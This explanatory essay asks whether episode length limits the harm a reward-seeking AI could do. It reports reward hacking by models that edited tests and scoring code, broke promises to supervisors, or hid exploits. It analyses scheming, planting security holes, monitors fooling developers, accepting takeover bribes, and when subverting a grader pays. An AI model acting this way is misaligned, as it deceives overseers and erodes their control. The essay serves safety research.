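# Episode length and the harm a reward-seeking AI could do within one episode

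## Reward, episodes and models that want reward

In AI safety research, a reward seeker is an AI model that wants a high score on its current training task as an end in itself and cares about nothing that comes later. The full name is "reward-on-the-episode seeker", where an episode is the stretch of behaviour whose consequences training rewards or punishes. Developers do not aim for such a model, but researchers worry that one could emerge as a side effect of reinforcement learning, a method companies use to teach language models to hold conversations, write software and carry out tasks on a computer.

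Reinforcement learning lets a system act, scores the result, and adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The system that acts is the agent, whatever responds to it is the environment, and the score is the reward. The survey *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the classical version for language models, in which the model writes one sequence of text and that sequence is the episode. The reward often comes from a reward model, a second model trained on human ratings to predict which answers people prefer. An agent that works with tools takes many actions before it receives any score, so a coding task shows better how the method works.

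### One training run

Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at repairing software. The developer starts it in a folder of code and tells it to fix a date function that gives wrong answers in leap years. The model lists the files, opens the one with the date function, and runs the project's twelve unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code gives the right output. Two fail. The model rewrites four lines, runs the tests again, sees that all twelve pass, and stops. The full record of its actions and the computer's responses is called the trajectory. A grading script then runs the tests again and gives a reward of 1 if all twelve pass and 0 otherwise.

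Next comes the update. The training program has the model attempt the same task several times, say eight, and three attempts succeed. In its simplest form, the rule for changing the model after each attempt is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(R-b)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here θ is the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), α is the step size, R is the reward and b is the average reward on this task. π is the probability that the model gives to action a_t after seeing s_t, which is everything that has happened so far. The gradient points in the direction that makes that action more probable. With three successes in eight attempts, b is 0.375, so the rule pushes the probability of every action in a successful attempt up with a weight of 0.625, and that of every action in a failed attempt down with a weight of 0.375.

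If the model opened an irrelevant file on its way to a correct repair, the update strengthens that action too. Alex Mallen of the AI safety group Redwood Research notes in *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) that giving language models a single reward at the end of the episode is standard practice. All the actions in a run then share one score, leaving aside any discounting of later rewards. The score also doesn't show how the model earned it.

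### From hacking to wanting reward

Suppose that in one attempt the model cannot find the bug and instead edits the test file so that the two failing tests no longer check anything. Twelve tests pass, the script gives a 1, and the update makes the model more likely to edit the tests next time. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend.

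AI models have cheated on the tests used to score their work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, used two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks. Redwood rewarded any solution that passed the unit tests, regardless of how the model got there, and both models learned to rewrite the test files. Models also cheat without a deliberate set-up. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, gives examples from several developers' models working on software and AI research tasks. Some models changed the scoring code, and others found the stored answer that the grader would compare theirs against. When METR asked, the models disavowed cheating and showed that they knew users would not want it.

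Reward hacking alone is weak evidence of what a model wants. One older game-playing agent, trained on a boat race, learned to circle and crash into targets for points and never finished the course, but nobody thinks it had a concept of a score. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a case from OpenAI in which a reward model happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models in training picked up the habit, OpenAI fine-tuned new models on their outputs, and several models ended up fixated on creatures. A model that learned this habit from reward would presumably keep mentioning goblins after the reward for it stopped, until further training gradually removed the habit.

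A model that wants reward works out what the grader checks for and provides it, whether that is goblins, passing tests or good manners. This requires situational awareness, meaning the model has to understand that it is in training and roughly what the training rewards.

Researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning tends to produce such a model. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward changes a model's weights and need not be one of its goals. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, accepts this but still thinks reward is a natural candidate for a model's goal, because a goal close to reward leads to high-scoring behaviour and training can find and penalise goals that differ from it. For example, if a model is curious in an environment where curiosity lowers its score, the update will push against curiosity. Mallen adds that wanting reward is a simple goal that applies in every training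 environment and needs no extra reasoning about the distant future. Højmark and colleagues argue that a model that correctly judges what its grader will reward gets the same marks as one that wants what the developers want, so training does not correct it.

These arguments better explain why reward-seeking would persist than why it would start. A loose collection of habits can also score well, and Mallen considers this a possible alternative to reward-seeking.

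### Carlsmith's four kinds of model

Joe Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to ask whether advanced AI systems would fake good behaviour in training to gain power later. To do this, he needed to sort the models that training might produce into four kinds, based on their goals. He assumes that a model with goals makes and carries out plans towards an objective, using some understanding of how the world works. The leap-year repair can illustrate all four kinds.

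A "training saint" wants what Carlsmith calls the specified goal, which is what the reward process rewards so long as nobody tampers with it. Here that is a date function that behaves as the tests require. The training saint would not touch the test file, because altering the tests would not improve the function. It can still go wrong if the developers specified the goal badly. For example, if the tests never check for security holes, it has no reason to care about security.

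The "misgeneralized non-training-gamer" has learned some other goal that happened to coincide with the specified one during training. For example, it might want error messages to disappear from the screen. It scored well because, in every training task, the messages disappeared once the bug was fixed. In a task where hiding the messages is easier than fixing the bug, it will hide them, fail the tests and get a low score, because it isn't thinking about the grader.

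A reward seeker wants the reward of 1, and will repair the function or edit the tests, whichever is more likely to get it. Carlsmith leaves open which part of the process such a model would care about (the test output, the grader's verdict, or the number in a database), and he expects models that care about different parts to behave quite differently in new situations. In his sense of the term, a reward seeker wants reward only within a limited time, so a model that wants as much reward as possible over all time doesn't count.

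The schemer also tries to score 1, but as a means to something beyond the episode. Suppose it wants copies of itself running on as many machines as possible in ten years. It reasons that a low score would lead training to change its goals, while a high score would leave them mostly intact and let it reach a position with more power. So it repairs the function very carefully. Carlsmith's gut estimate was a roughly 25% chance of getting a schemer if developers use ordinary methods to train a goal-directed, situationally aware model of somewhat better than human ability.

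On an easy task all four hand in the same corrected function, but they behave differently when circumstances change. Carlsmith discusses one way to bring out these differences, which he calls an honest test. Developers give a model real control over the scoring of its current episode, tell it so truthfully, and observe what it does. A reward seeker has strong reason to give itself the maximum score, since any punishment would come after the period it cares about. A schemer has reason to decline. However, the model may not believe the offer. If developers then train against the models that accept, Mallen warns in his Redwood Research essay, they may only teach the next model to be more suspicious.

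Carlsmith expects that a real model could pursue a mix of reward, the specified goal and something else. He hopes, without claiming to prove it, that the analysis of each pure type also applies to the matching part of a mixed model.

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) tells a deliberately simplified story in which a company trains a model called Alex with human feedback on a wide range of tasks. Alex discovers that it scores best by looking safe and, now and then, by deceiving the people who rate it, which Cotra calls playing the training game. The damage is small while the company keeps Alex in the laboratory. Once many copies are working in the outside world and their human overseers have lost track of what they are doing, the best way to get reward is to seize control of the rewards and defend that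 control against people. A reward-maximising Alex does this to keep its rewards high indefinitely. Carlsmith objects that Cotra's account does not separate wanting reward on the episode from wanting reward indefinitely.

### What current models seem to want

Most of the evidence up to summer 2026 concerns hacking. Mallen writes in Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) that current systems routinely take unintended routes to a good score, such as writing the expected test answers directly into the code, training on the test data, or playing down problems in their own work. In METR's June 2026 evaluation, which Højmark and colleagues cite, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had run on the same agent software. For example, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a concealed set of tests.

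It is harder to tell whether a model hacks because it wants reward. The most direct attempt to measure this is a study by Højmark and colleagues, which changes what a model believes about its grader and checks whether its behaviour changes to match. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and trained copies of each further on invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy learned the reverse. The beliefs about the grader and the leadership have to conflict because a model that learns only what the grader rewards may assume that users want the same thing and try in good faith to provide it.

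Each copy then faced a coding task that it could not finish without a certain editing tool. To get the access it needed, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. Whether the late version of o3 kept its promise depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewards. It broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

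A second experiment suggests that the later model had not simply become better at absorbing documents. The team repeated the exercise with trivial matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly favored the grader over other authorities as training went on. When the conflict was between, say, users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed comparatively little.

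The same method also gives evidence on whether a habit of hacking can become a desire for reward. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's supposed preference for how to build a list by an average of 33 percentage points. The version that Redwood had taught to edit tests shifted by 86 points, though the documents never mentioned that hack. Training one narrow form of cheating seems to have made this model more attentive to graders in general. With Kimi K2.5, the other model that Redwood had taught to hack, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points, so the effect may vary a good deal between models.

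The o3 results are limited evidence because they come from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and from versions that OpenAI had not yet put through safety training. A more important limit here is that the team uses "reward-seeking" more broadly than Carlsmith does. Their term covers any model that adjusts its behaviour to what it thinks a grader or monitor approves of, whether it values the approval in itself or as a means to something later. That includes schemers, which would also break the promise.

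Evidence from more recent models points the same way but is not conclusive. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found internal traces of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, in cases where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. However, a model can be aware of a grader and still ignore it. The evidence for Claude Fable 5 is slightly stronger, because the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell when Anthropic suppressed its internal representation of the grader.

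Mallen judges the misalignment of current systems to be "still somewhat incoherent", but says it increasingly resembles what he calls fitness-seeking, a family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluation that includes wanting reward on the episode. None of this work shows a deployed model that wants only reward on the episode, so the pure reward seeker is for now an idealisation. The main reason to think it less dangerous than a schemer is that it doesn't care what happens after the episode, so its plans have to succeed before the episode ends. Does the length of the episode therefore limit the harm it would do?

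## What counts as one episode

Any limit that episode length puts on harm depends on where the episode ends, and developers do not settle that by choosing what to call an episode. They can call one chat an episode while training still rewards the model for what happens in the next chat. Carlsmith therefore distinguishes the intuitive episode, the unit developers find it natural to call an episode, from the incentivized episode, the span that matters for a reward seeker.

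### Two meanings of the word

A model's incentivized episode is the period after it acts over which training punishes it for ignoring the consequences of its action. Training does not correct the model for ignoring later consequences, because they cannot affect any update to its weights. In Carlsmith's example, developers train a model to collect as many gold coins as it can in ten minutes and compute the reward from the coins it has at the end. A coin it finds in the eleventh minute has no effect on its weights, so the episode lasts ten minutes.

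An episode cannot be longer than the training run. If training starts on 1 January and ends on 1 July, no update can depend on anything that happens after 1 July, so no episode can exceed six months. If the model acts on 1 June, the episode can extend at most one month past that action.

A model could still learn goals that extend past the episode. The coin collector could learn to want coins over all time, because a model with that goal may earn just as much reward in the first ten minutes, and the goal may be simpler. Carlsmith compares this with evolution, which has run for only a few billion years and so cannot have selected for anything that happens a trillion years from now, yet has produced some people who plan on that scale. He calls such goals "beyond-episode", and a model that learns one could become a schemer even if its training episodes are short.

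The intuitive episode has no technical definition. For a chess program it might be one game, and for a chatbot one conversation. It often matches the incentivized episode, since developers tend to give the reward at the end of such a unit and reset the environment before the next one. But Carlsmith warns against assuming this. For example, a developer training a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text might call each prediction an episode. But the model's calculations at one token also feed into its predictions of later ones, so training pushes it to prepare for tokens further ahead.

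### A choice between today and tomorrow

Carlsmith illustrates the gap between the two with a dilemma. Each day an agent can either take 1 point for itself, which counts as defecting, or give 10 points to the next day's agent, which counts as cooperating. The developers call each day an episode. The agent's reward today then depends on its own choice and on yesterday's:

| | Defects today | Cooperates today |
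|---|---|---|
| Yesterday's agent cooperated | 11 | 10 |
| Yesterday's agent defected | 1 | 0 |

An agent that always cooperates earns 10 points a day, and one that always defects earns 1. But on any single day, defecting earns one point more than cooperating, whatever happened the day before. If training teaches the agent to cooperate, some part of the training process is taking into account how actions affect reward on later days, so the incentivized episode is longer than one day.

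*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes an experiment of this kind with smaller payoffs. Defecting raised the agent's reward by half a point immediately and lowered it by a full point in the next round. The agent could not see what it had done in the previous round, and the researchers set the learning algorithm to count only the current reward.

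A simple policy-gradient method, which strengthens actions that score above average, as in the leap-year repair, learned to defect almost every time. With Carlsmith's payoffs, an agent that cooperates half the time averages 5.5 points. If it cooperates on a day after cooperation, it gets 10 points, which is 4.5 above average, so the update strengthens cooperation. Carlsmith says he finds this confusing, because these high-scoring days seem to reinforce the kind of policy that brings them about. But if the agent cooperates on a day after defection, it gets 0, which is 5.5 below average. Across both kinds of day, cooperation scores half a point below average and defection half a point above. Days after cooperation are equally common for both choices, so their effect cancels and the agent drifts towards defection.

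Krueger and colleagues got a different result with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running average of the reward for each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent ended up cooperating most of the time, although it counted only the current reward. The agent mostly repeats its previous action, so its average for cooperation comes mainly from rounds that followed cooperation, in which it scored 0. When it defects by chance, it gains half a point and its average for defection rises. If that average becomes the higher one, the agent keeps defecting, but it now loses half a point each round and the average falls again. The two averages stayed close together, at about −0.07, and the agent kept returning to cooperation.

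This happened only when the researchers gave the agent one invented memory of a defection that had scored badly and recorded the round before the first as cooperation. Otherwise, it always learned to defect.

Population-based training also produced cooperation. This method trains many agents side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each agent's own updates ignored the future, but large populations often learned to cooperate anyway. The researchers suggest that because the copying step judges agents after several rounds, it can favour those whose earlier choices led to later rewards. They also suggest that copying favours cooperators even when it happens after every round, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too and is now benefiting from that. To test the effect of the longer time span, they replaced the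 copying step with one that optimised the total reward over each interval, and cooperation appeared only when intervals were longer than one round.

Krueger and colleagues also found a partial remedy, which they call context swapping. They moved each agent to a different copy of the environment after every round, so that a different agent benefited from its cooperation. Cooperation then fell nearly to the level of ordinary training in most set-ups, though it still reached as much as 20% with ten agents and copying after every round. Swapping did not help in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had changed users' interests faster and further than ordinary training.

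These agents had one or two adjustable numbers and could not plan, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a capable language model would do. But it shows that setting an algorithm to count only the current reward does not guarantee that the unit is closed. Companies mostly train language models with variants of the policy gradient, the method whose agents defected, but they also choose between models and training recipes, and that selection can favour behaviour that does better over longer periods. Carlsmith considers such outer layers of selection much weaker than the updates. That seems right as long as the layers are few and slow.

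### Actions that share a reward

Mallen, in his essay for Redwood Research, defines an episode as the set of actions that share reward with the current action. This definition is easier to apply to a real training run because a developer can find an episode's boundaries by looking at which actions receive the same score. Those boundaries need not match the boundaries of a transcript, the written record of one session.

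An episode can be shorter than a transcript. Suppose the model finishes the leap-year repair, the grading script scores the code, and the developer then asks the model in the same session whether it cut any corners. A second grader scores only the honesty of that answer. The repair and the answer are then separate episodes in one transcript. A reward seeker that had edited the test file would have good reason to admit it, since the admission earns a reward and can no longer lower the score for the repair. Mallen gives self-review and confessions of reward hacking as examples of this.

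An episode can also be longer than one session. Suppose ten copies of a model each write one part of a program in separate sessions, and the developer runs a single set of tests on the finished program and gives all ten the same score. Because the copies share a reward, their ten sessions form one episode. A reward seeker in any of those sessions would care how the other copies do.

Mallen's definition of an episode covers the model's actions, while Carlsmith's covers their consequences, so the two can give episodes of different lengths. Suppose the developer waits a week after the repair, counts the bug reports from users, and only then gives the reward. The episode ends with the model's last action by Mallen's definition, but includes the whole week by Carlsmith's, because the bug reports affect the update. The week matters to a reward seeker because it could raise its reward by doing things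 during the repair that reduce the number of reports, including making them harder to file.

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and this used to limit the length of episodes in practice. Developers can now train on longer episodes by having the agent summarise its own history. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou et al., 2026) describes one such method. When the agent has fewer than 10,240 tokens of space left, it receives a fixed instruction to write down the original goal, what it has done, any unsolved errors and plausible next steps. The agent then continues from that summary, together with its two most recent actions and the computer's responses.

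Li and colleagues allow up to three summaries in one run. With windows of 64,000 and 80,000 tokens, that gives runs of up to roughly 256,000 and 320,000 tokens. Every part of the run, including the summaries, gets the same reward, which depends on whether the final code is correct. So the agent that wrote the first summary shares a reward with the agent that finishes the job, even though the later one cannot read most of what the earlier one did. When they kept the coding model fixed and changed only the model that wrote the summaries, the success rate on a standard set of software repairs ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%. They report that the method is part of the training of GLM-5.2, an openly released model.

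*ReSum* (2025), a similar method for agents that search for information, calls the pieces between summaries "episodes", but the whole run receives a single reward for its final answer. The pieces are intuitive episodes, and the incentivized episode is the whole run. *RECAP* (2026) argues that a single final reward is a noisy guide to whether any particular summary was good, and adds a separate signal that scores each summary directly. Each summary then receives its own reward as well as a share of the final one, so the boundary between episodes becomes less clear.

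### Discounting and time limits

So far an episode has had a sharp edge, with consequences either inside or outside it. Many training methods instead give later rewards less weight. They strengthen each action according to its return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it, multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

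If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, as in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. If γ is 1, a reward counts in full however late it comes. In Carlsmith's dilemma, an algorithm that carried returns from one day to the next with γ = 0.9 would credit cooperation with 0.9 × 10 = 9 points and defection with 1, so the agent would learn to cooperate. Cooperation gets more credit than defection whenever γ is above 0.1.

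On longer tasks, the episode has no sharp effective end because discounting gradually reduces the weight of later rewards. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 10 points counts for about 3.7 if it arrives after 100 steps and for less than a thousandth of a point after 1,000. An agent offered 1 point now or 10 points later should wait up to 229 steps for the larger reward, compared with 21 steps if γ = 0.9. In both cases, a reward a thousand steps away is formally inside the episode but has almost no influence on what the agent learns.

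Language-model training often does not discount later rewards. Li and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 1, though another setting in their method still gives early actions somewhat weaker credit for the final result. When there is no discount and the only reward comes at the end, every action in the episode has the same return. Mallen points out that a model seeking the return on a single action would then behave just like one seeking the reward on the episode.

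Time limits complicate the definition of an episode because developers can treat them in two ways. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes tasks where the limit is real from tasks where it exists only to make training more varied. An agent that knows about a real limit learns to use it. In one of the paper's test problems, an agent can stay where it is and earn nothing, or jump into a trap, gaining 1 point for the jump but losing 1 point on every later step. The best policy is to stay put until the last step and then jump, because the episode ends before any points are lost. The team also trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop as far as possible in 300 steps. When the robot could see how much time remained, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, and fell.

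If the developers want a robot that keeps hopping, that is a bad lesson. The remedy uses a value estimate, a prediction of how much reward the agent can still expect from its current situation. Many algorithms train such an estimate alongside the agent and use it as a stand-in for rewards that have not come in yet. When a run ends because the robot has fallen, the learning target for the last step is just the reward r. When the run ends only because time is up, Pardo and colleagues use

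$$y = r + \gamma\,\hat v(s')$$

where $\hat v(s')$ is the estimated value of the situation in which the clock stopped. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for every step it stays upright and γ is 0.99. If it could stay upright forever, its situation would be worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points. Under the ordinary treatment, the last step is worth 1 point whether the robot ends up standing or on the floor. Under the new one it is worth 1 if the robot falls and 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 if it is still standing.

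The correction made a large difference to behaviour. An agent that used it and trained only on 200-step runs later hopped for at least a million steps. It had learned to protect its position beyond the time limit, although it had never trained past that point.

When a language model works on tasks with a clear end, developers can score an unfinished task as a failure and add nothing for future reward. But Li and colleagues already train a second network to estimate future reward from any point in a run. If developers cut long tasks into pieces and added such estimates for the part left out, each piece would teach the model to pursue reward in later pieces.

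### Is the concept confused?

The time-limit result is a problem for Carlsmith's definition. He restricts the incentivized episode to consequences that happen and then affect an update, and explicitly excludes predictions of consequences. The value estimate is a prediction, so by his rule the hopping robot's episode ends at 200 steps, even though training clearly pushed it to take later steps into account.

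A comment under Carlsmith's text on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, makes a more general objection. Carlsmith says we can know "by definition" that training does not directly pressure the model to care about anything beyond the episode. The commenter replies that no definition can establish this. Developers could reward behaviour that suggests the model cares about the distant future. With good enough tools for reading a model's internals, they could also reward the patterns that make up such caring. All of these rewards could arrive within ten minutes. It would be strange to say that training designed to produce long-term goals does not directly pressure the model to have them.

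The commenter suggests calling it the "incentivizing" episode instead. By definition, the events that do the incentivising are those that cause the updates, but what they incentivise is an empirical question. The commenter thinks the word "direct" does not help, because someone who keeps a number small also keeps its square small, and it makes no difference which of the two they adjust. Training can favour a long-term goal even if a high score doesn't require one, as long as models that score well are more likely to have one.

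Carlsmith had already conceded part of this. He discusses a company that wants a model to maximise long-term profit and rewards it immediately for decisions that look good for long-term profit. If the supervisors judge well, the highest-scoring model may be one that wants long-term profit. He accepts that it is natural to say training directly pressures the model towards that goal, but he still calls the goal beyond-episode and admits that a precise definition is tricky.

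The objection shows that the claim is not true "by definition". We can know which events can change an update without knowing which goals the updates will favour, and the hopping robot is a working example. This weakens one reason to expect that short episodes will seldom produce schemers. The commenter allows that the practical effect could be small if such pressure turns out to be rare.

It is much less of a problem when the concept is applied to reward seekers. For a model that pursues only its score, only events that can still change that score matter, and Carlsmith's definition identifies those fairly well. The definition works even with the value estimate. A reward seeker in the robot's position would try to make the estimate high when time runs out, which means leaving things in a state that looks promising. What happens afterwards would not matter to it. If the estimate is accurate,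 a state that looks promising will usually be promising, but a capable model might find states that the estimate overrates.

### Rewards that change later

Carlsmith warns that developers can lengthen the episode by going back to correct the score when they discover cheating. Suppose a company audits coding runs a month after they happened, finds that the model edited the test file in some of them, changes those rewards from 1 to 0 and trains on the corrected scores. The updates then depend on what the auditors found. A model that hid its edits well gets more reward than one that did not, so a reward seeker has a reason to care about the audit. If the company might reopen any score at any time, the episode has no clear end.

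The same thing could happen without any edits, through the way a model generalises. A model might come to care about a number in a database and want it never to change. It would then have reason to gain and keep power for as long as the database exists. Such a model closely resembles a reward seeker, and if training never revises a score after recording it, the developer gets no evidence from training about which of the two they have.

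Leaving known cheating in the training data is also unattractive, because training would keep rewarding it. Developers could discard those runs, or set a date after which no score can change. A fixed date limits the actual length of the episode, but it affects a reward seeker's behavior only if the model knows about the date and believes it.

### The episode the model thinks it is in

A model cannot observe the update rule, so it has to infer from its instructions, its surroundings and its earlier training which of its actions share a reward and when they are scored. Its behaviour depends on what it infers, and it can take the episode to be longer or shorter than it is. Højmark and colleagues changed o3's behaviour by changing its beliefs about what a grader rewards. Beliefs about when grading ends may be just as easy to change, but their experiment did not vary them.

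An episode is hardest to define in deployment, when the model does real work for users and often receives no reward. Mallen of Redwood Research thinks it is uncertain what a reward seeker would do then. If developers keep training the model on its deployed work, it still has an episode. Otherwise, it might still behave as though it were in training. Mallen distinguishes a model that always acts as if it is being trained, however strong the evidence against this, from one that gives less weight to its desire for reward as it becomes surer that nobody is scoring it. The second model would fall back on whatever other motives it has.

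Training may favour a model that always assumes it is in training, because a model that sometimes mistakes training for deployment and stops trying will score worse. But Mallen notes that this pressure may be weak. If nothing in training looks as real as actual deployment, a model could have a strong tendency to stop trying in deployment without that tendency ever lowering its training score.

A model that always assumes it is in training still has to decide which training task it is in. Mallen expects it to pick the most plausible one, based on what it has seen before. Suppose a company has such a model run its accounts for a month. If it was trained on tasks that took an afternoon and ended with a check of the books, it may treat each afternoon as an episode and aim for clean books by evening. If it was also trained on projects that ran for weeks, with one score at the end, it may treat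 the whole month as a single episode and plan accordingly, even though the developers never meant to score that month.

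## The argument that a short episode limits harm

Carlsmith makes the argument while explaining why schemers worry him more than reward seekers do. He imagines that no AI system will be able to take over, or to seize control of the process that assigns reward, for at least six months. A reward seeker with a shorter episode has no incentive to attempt either, or to help another system do so, because it doesn't care about benefits that arrive after the episode ends. A schemer that wants power in ten years, however, can start preparing today.

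The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The model values reward on the current episode and nothing else.
2. A harmful act is therefore worth doing, to the model, only if it pays off before the episode ends.
3. Gaining control of the reward process, or of the people who run it, takes longer than the episode.
4. So the model will not try to gain that control.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it concerns only harm that takes a long time to earn the model reward. Some harms need only a few actions, and a model could carry them out in an episode of a few minutes.

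### What a reward seeker would leave alone

If the argument works, it rules out what Carlsmith calls early undermining, in which a misaligned AI weakens human control before it is strong enough to take over. The AI might plant security holes in a developer's code for a later escape, or produce safety research that will fail in ways that help a takeover. If episodes are short, a reward seeker gains nothing from a security hole that becomes useful next year.

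A reward-seeking AI with a short episode would still do bad work wherever bad work scores well. Carlsmith compares this to software written to impress a supervisor who knows nothing about programming, even if the software has bugs. A schemer's work may be more like software written to embezzle money from the company. A weak supervisor could miss either the bugs or the theft, but Carlsmith thinks it matters which one the company gets.

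Carlsmith also argues that a reward seeker with evidence that other AIs are planning a takeover has an incentive to show that evidence to humans if doing so would earn it more reward on its episode. Mallen of Redwood Research expects a reward seeker to inform even on another copy of itself, because each copy wants its own score. He therefore thinks developers could use one copy of a reward-seeking model to monitor another, which would be much riskier with a schemer.

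However, the monitor reports a plot only if it expects the developer to recognise it as one. Mallen points out that a capable enough model could produce attacks that look harmless even on careful inspection, and then the monitor may get more reward by staying quiet. A reward seeker also has a reason to invent plots if the developer rewards reports that it cannot check.

### Does the model care only about this episode?

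The experiments on o3 described earlier partly support the idea that models pursue what a grader wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a short account of that work, adds a small example. The researchers asked a model from late in its training for a random odd number, but left a stray block of data in the prompt describing a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. Like the broken promises, this answer fits a schemer as well as a reward seeker, so it is weak evidence about whether the model also cares about next year.

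Mallen's essay for Redwood Research discusses the possibility that a model mostly wants reward on the episode but also cares slightly about long-term power. An honest test would probably still expose such a model, because the large reward would outweigh its slight interest in the future. Early undermining is different because it often sacrifices hardly any reward. A model writing a login system could leave a subtle security hole in it and get the same score. Its interest in long-term power gives it a reason to leave the hole, and its desire for reward gives it no reason not to.

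The desire for reward does not make the model careful either, if nobody will find the hole before the episode ends. Carlsmith thinks schemers might avoid all misbehaviour until they are extremely confident that nobody will catch them, since exposure would help humans prevent the takeover that schemers want. A mostly reward-seeking model with a little long-term ambition may therefore take risks that a patient schemer would not.

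A model's motives can also change while it is working. Mallen's later piece for Redwood Research describes a reward seeker that finds overwhelming evidence that nobody is scoring it. Its desire for a high score no longer guides its actions, so it may reflect on what it wants, with unpredictable results. Even if only one copy settled on an ambitious long-term goal, it could pass that goal to others through shared files or messages. Mallen expects such goals to spread more easily than the desire for immediate reward, since a model that cares only about its present score has little reason to influence what other copies will want later. He calls his analysis speculative.

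Carlsmith thinks that training on month-long episodes somewhat raises the chance that a model develops a goal that extends beyond the episode, because the model gets used to reasoning about distant consequences and becomes better at predicting them. He also has a hunch that a model trained to care about a month or a year is more likely than one trained on five minutes to come to care about the indefinite future, though he says he doesn't know how to justify it.

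Practical limits keep episodes short, but they also push developers towards other methods. A company that trained a model on its real profits over a year would need a year to score each attempt, so it may prefer to reward decisions that look profitable, as in Carlsmith's earlier example. He warns that such judgements are imprecise. A supervisor may be able to tell that a decision will probably help the company in three years, but not whether it will also cause a lot of harm to others. This makes it hard for training to separate the long-term goal the company wants from similar ones it does not want, and the problem can arise even if the episode lasts only a few minutes.

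### Can a late payment count?

A harmful act can raise an episode's score after the episode ends if somebody can still change that score. This can happen when developers correct old scores, as the previous section explained. Mallen of Redwood Research describes another case, in which an AI or a person trying to seize power promises a reward seeker a higher score in return for help.

Anyone who controlled the company's training computers could easily keep this promise by raising the model's score, so the model might believe the offer if the takeover looked likely to succeed. In Carlsmith's case, plotters who need six months could then recruit a model whose episodes last an afternoon. Mallen thinks it is plausible, though quite uncertain, that the model could respond to rewards it expects even if no one sends it a message.

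Whether a reward seeker would accept depends on whether it counts a number changed six months later as reward on its episode. Ordinary training never rewards it this way, so it has had little chance to learn to count it. In a Redwood Research essay on monitors, Mallen suggests deleting the records of a monitor's work so that nobody could later train on them. He is unsure how much this would help, because a future ruler could find other ways to reward the model.

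### How long does it take to gain control?

Carlsmith's six months is an assumption he chose to make the logic clear. Whether control takes longer than the episode depends on what the model tries to control. A model can take over part of its reward process in a few commands by editing a test file. Mallen says that a model seeking the reward used in training would overwrite the reward value if it found a bug that let it. Taking over the company's training computers would be much harder, and disempowering humanity harder still.

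If the model cares only about this episode's reward, it also doesn't need to keep control after the update has used the score. The premise is therefore plausible for a takeover of the world and false for a takeover of a grading script. For cases in between, such as seizing part of a company's computer network, whether the premise holds depends on the model's skill and access.

The longer an episode lasts, the more harm a reward seeker has time to do within it. In Carlsmith's example, a reward seeker trained on month-long episodes has an incentive to support any seizure of the reward process that will bring it reward within the month. He concedes that the argument is less reassuring for longer episodes.

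A long episode also gives the model a reason to hide. If humans would shut it down mid-episode on discovering its goal, it has to look harmless until its plan succeeds. A reward seeker that expects to gain control of its grader in the fourth week has good reason to do blameless work for the first three. During that time, its behaviour would look the same to developers as a schemer's.

Mallen at Redwood Research argues that the risk depends on how long the model thinks its episode is when it has the means to do serious damage, and on whether the episode holds enough actions to carry out a takeover. A model that builds one training environment and then receives its reward is unlikely to be able to disempower humanity first. If the model treats its whole deployment as one episode, taking over becomes a much more plausible way to get a high score. He adds that reward seekers could cooperate across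 episodes, which would let them use more actions than any one episode contains.

Companies might create very long episodes without meaning to. In his later piece for Redwood Research, Mallen considers a company that keeps training a model on real work. If the company scores each action by how much it is estimated to contribute to the whole deployment's success, the model may learn to treat the deployment as a single task. He is unsure of the technical details, partly because no company has a large set of complete deployments to train the estimator on.

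### When subversion pays

The argument so far treats a harmful plan as either possible or impossible within the episode, but a model would usually face a gamble. Say that honest work earns an expected reward of r, between 0 and 1. An attempt to seize control of the grader earns 1 if it succeeds, which happens with probability p. If it fails, the model gets a score of −c. A model that maximises its expected reward prefers subversion when

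$$p - (1-p)\,c > r, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{r+c}{1+c}$$

| Reward for honest work, r | Cost of failure, c | Subversion pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

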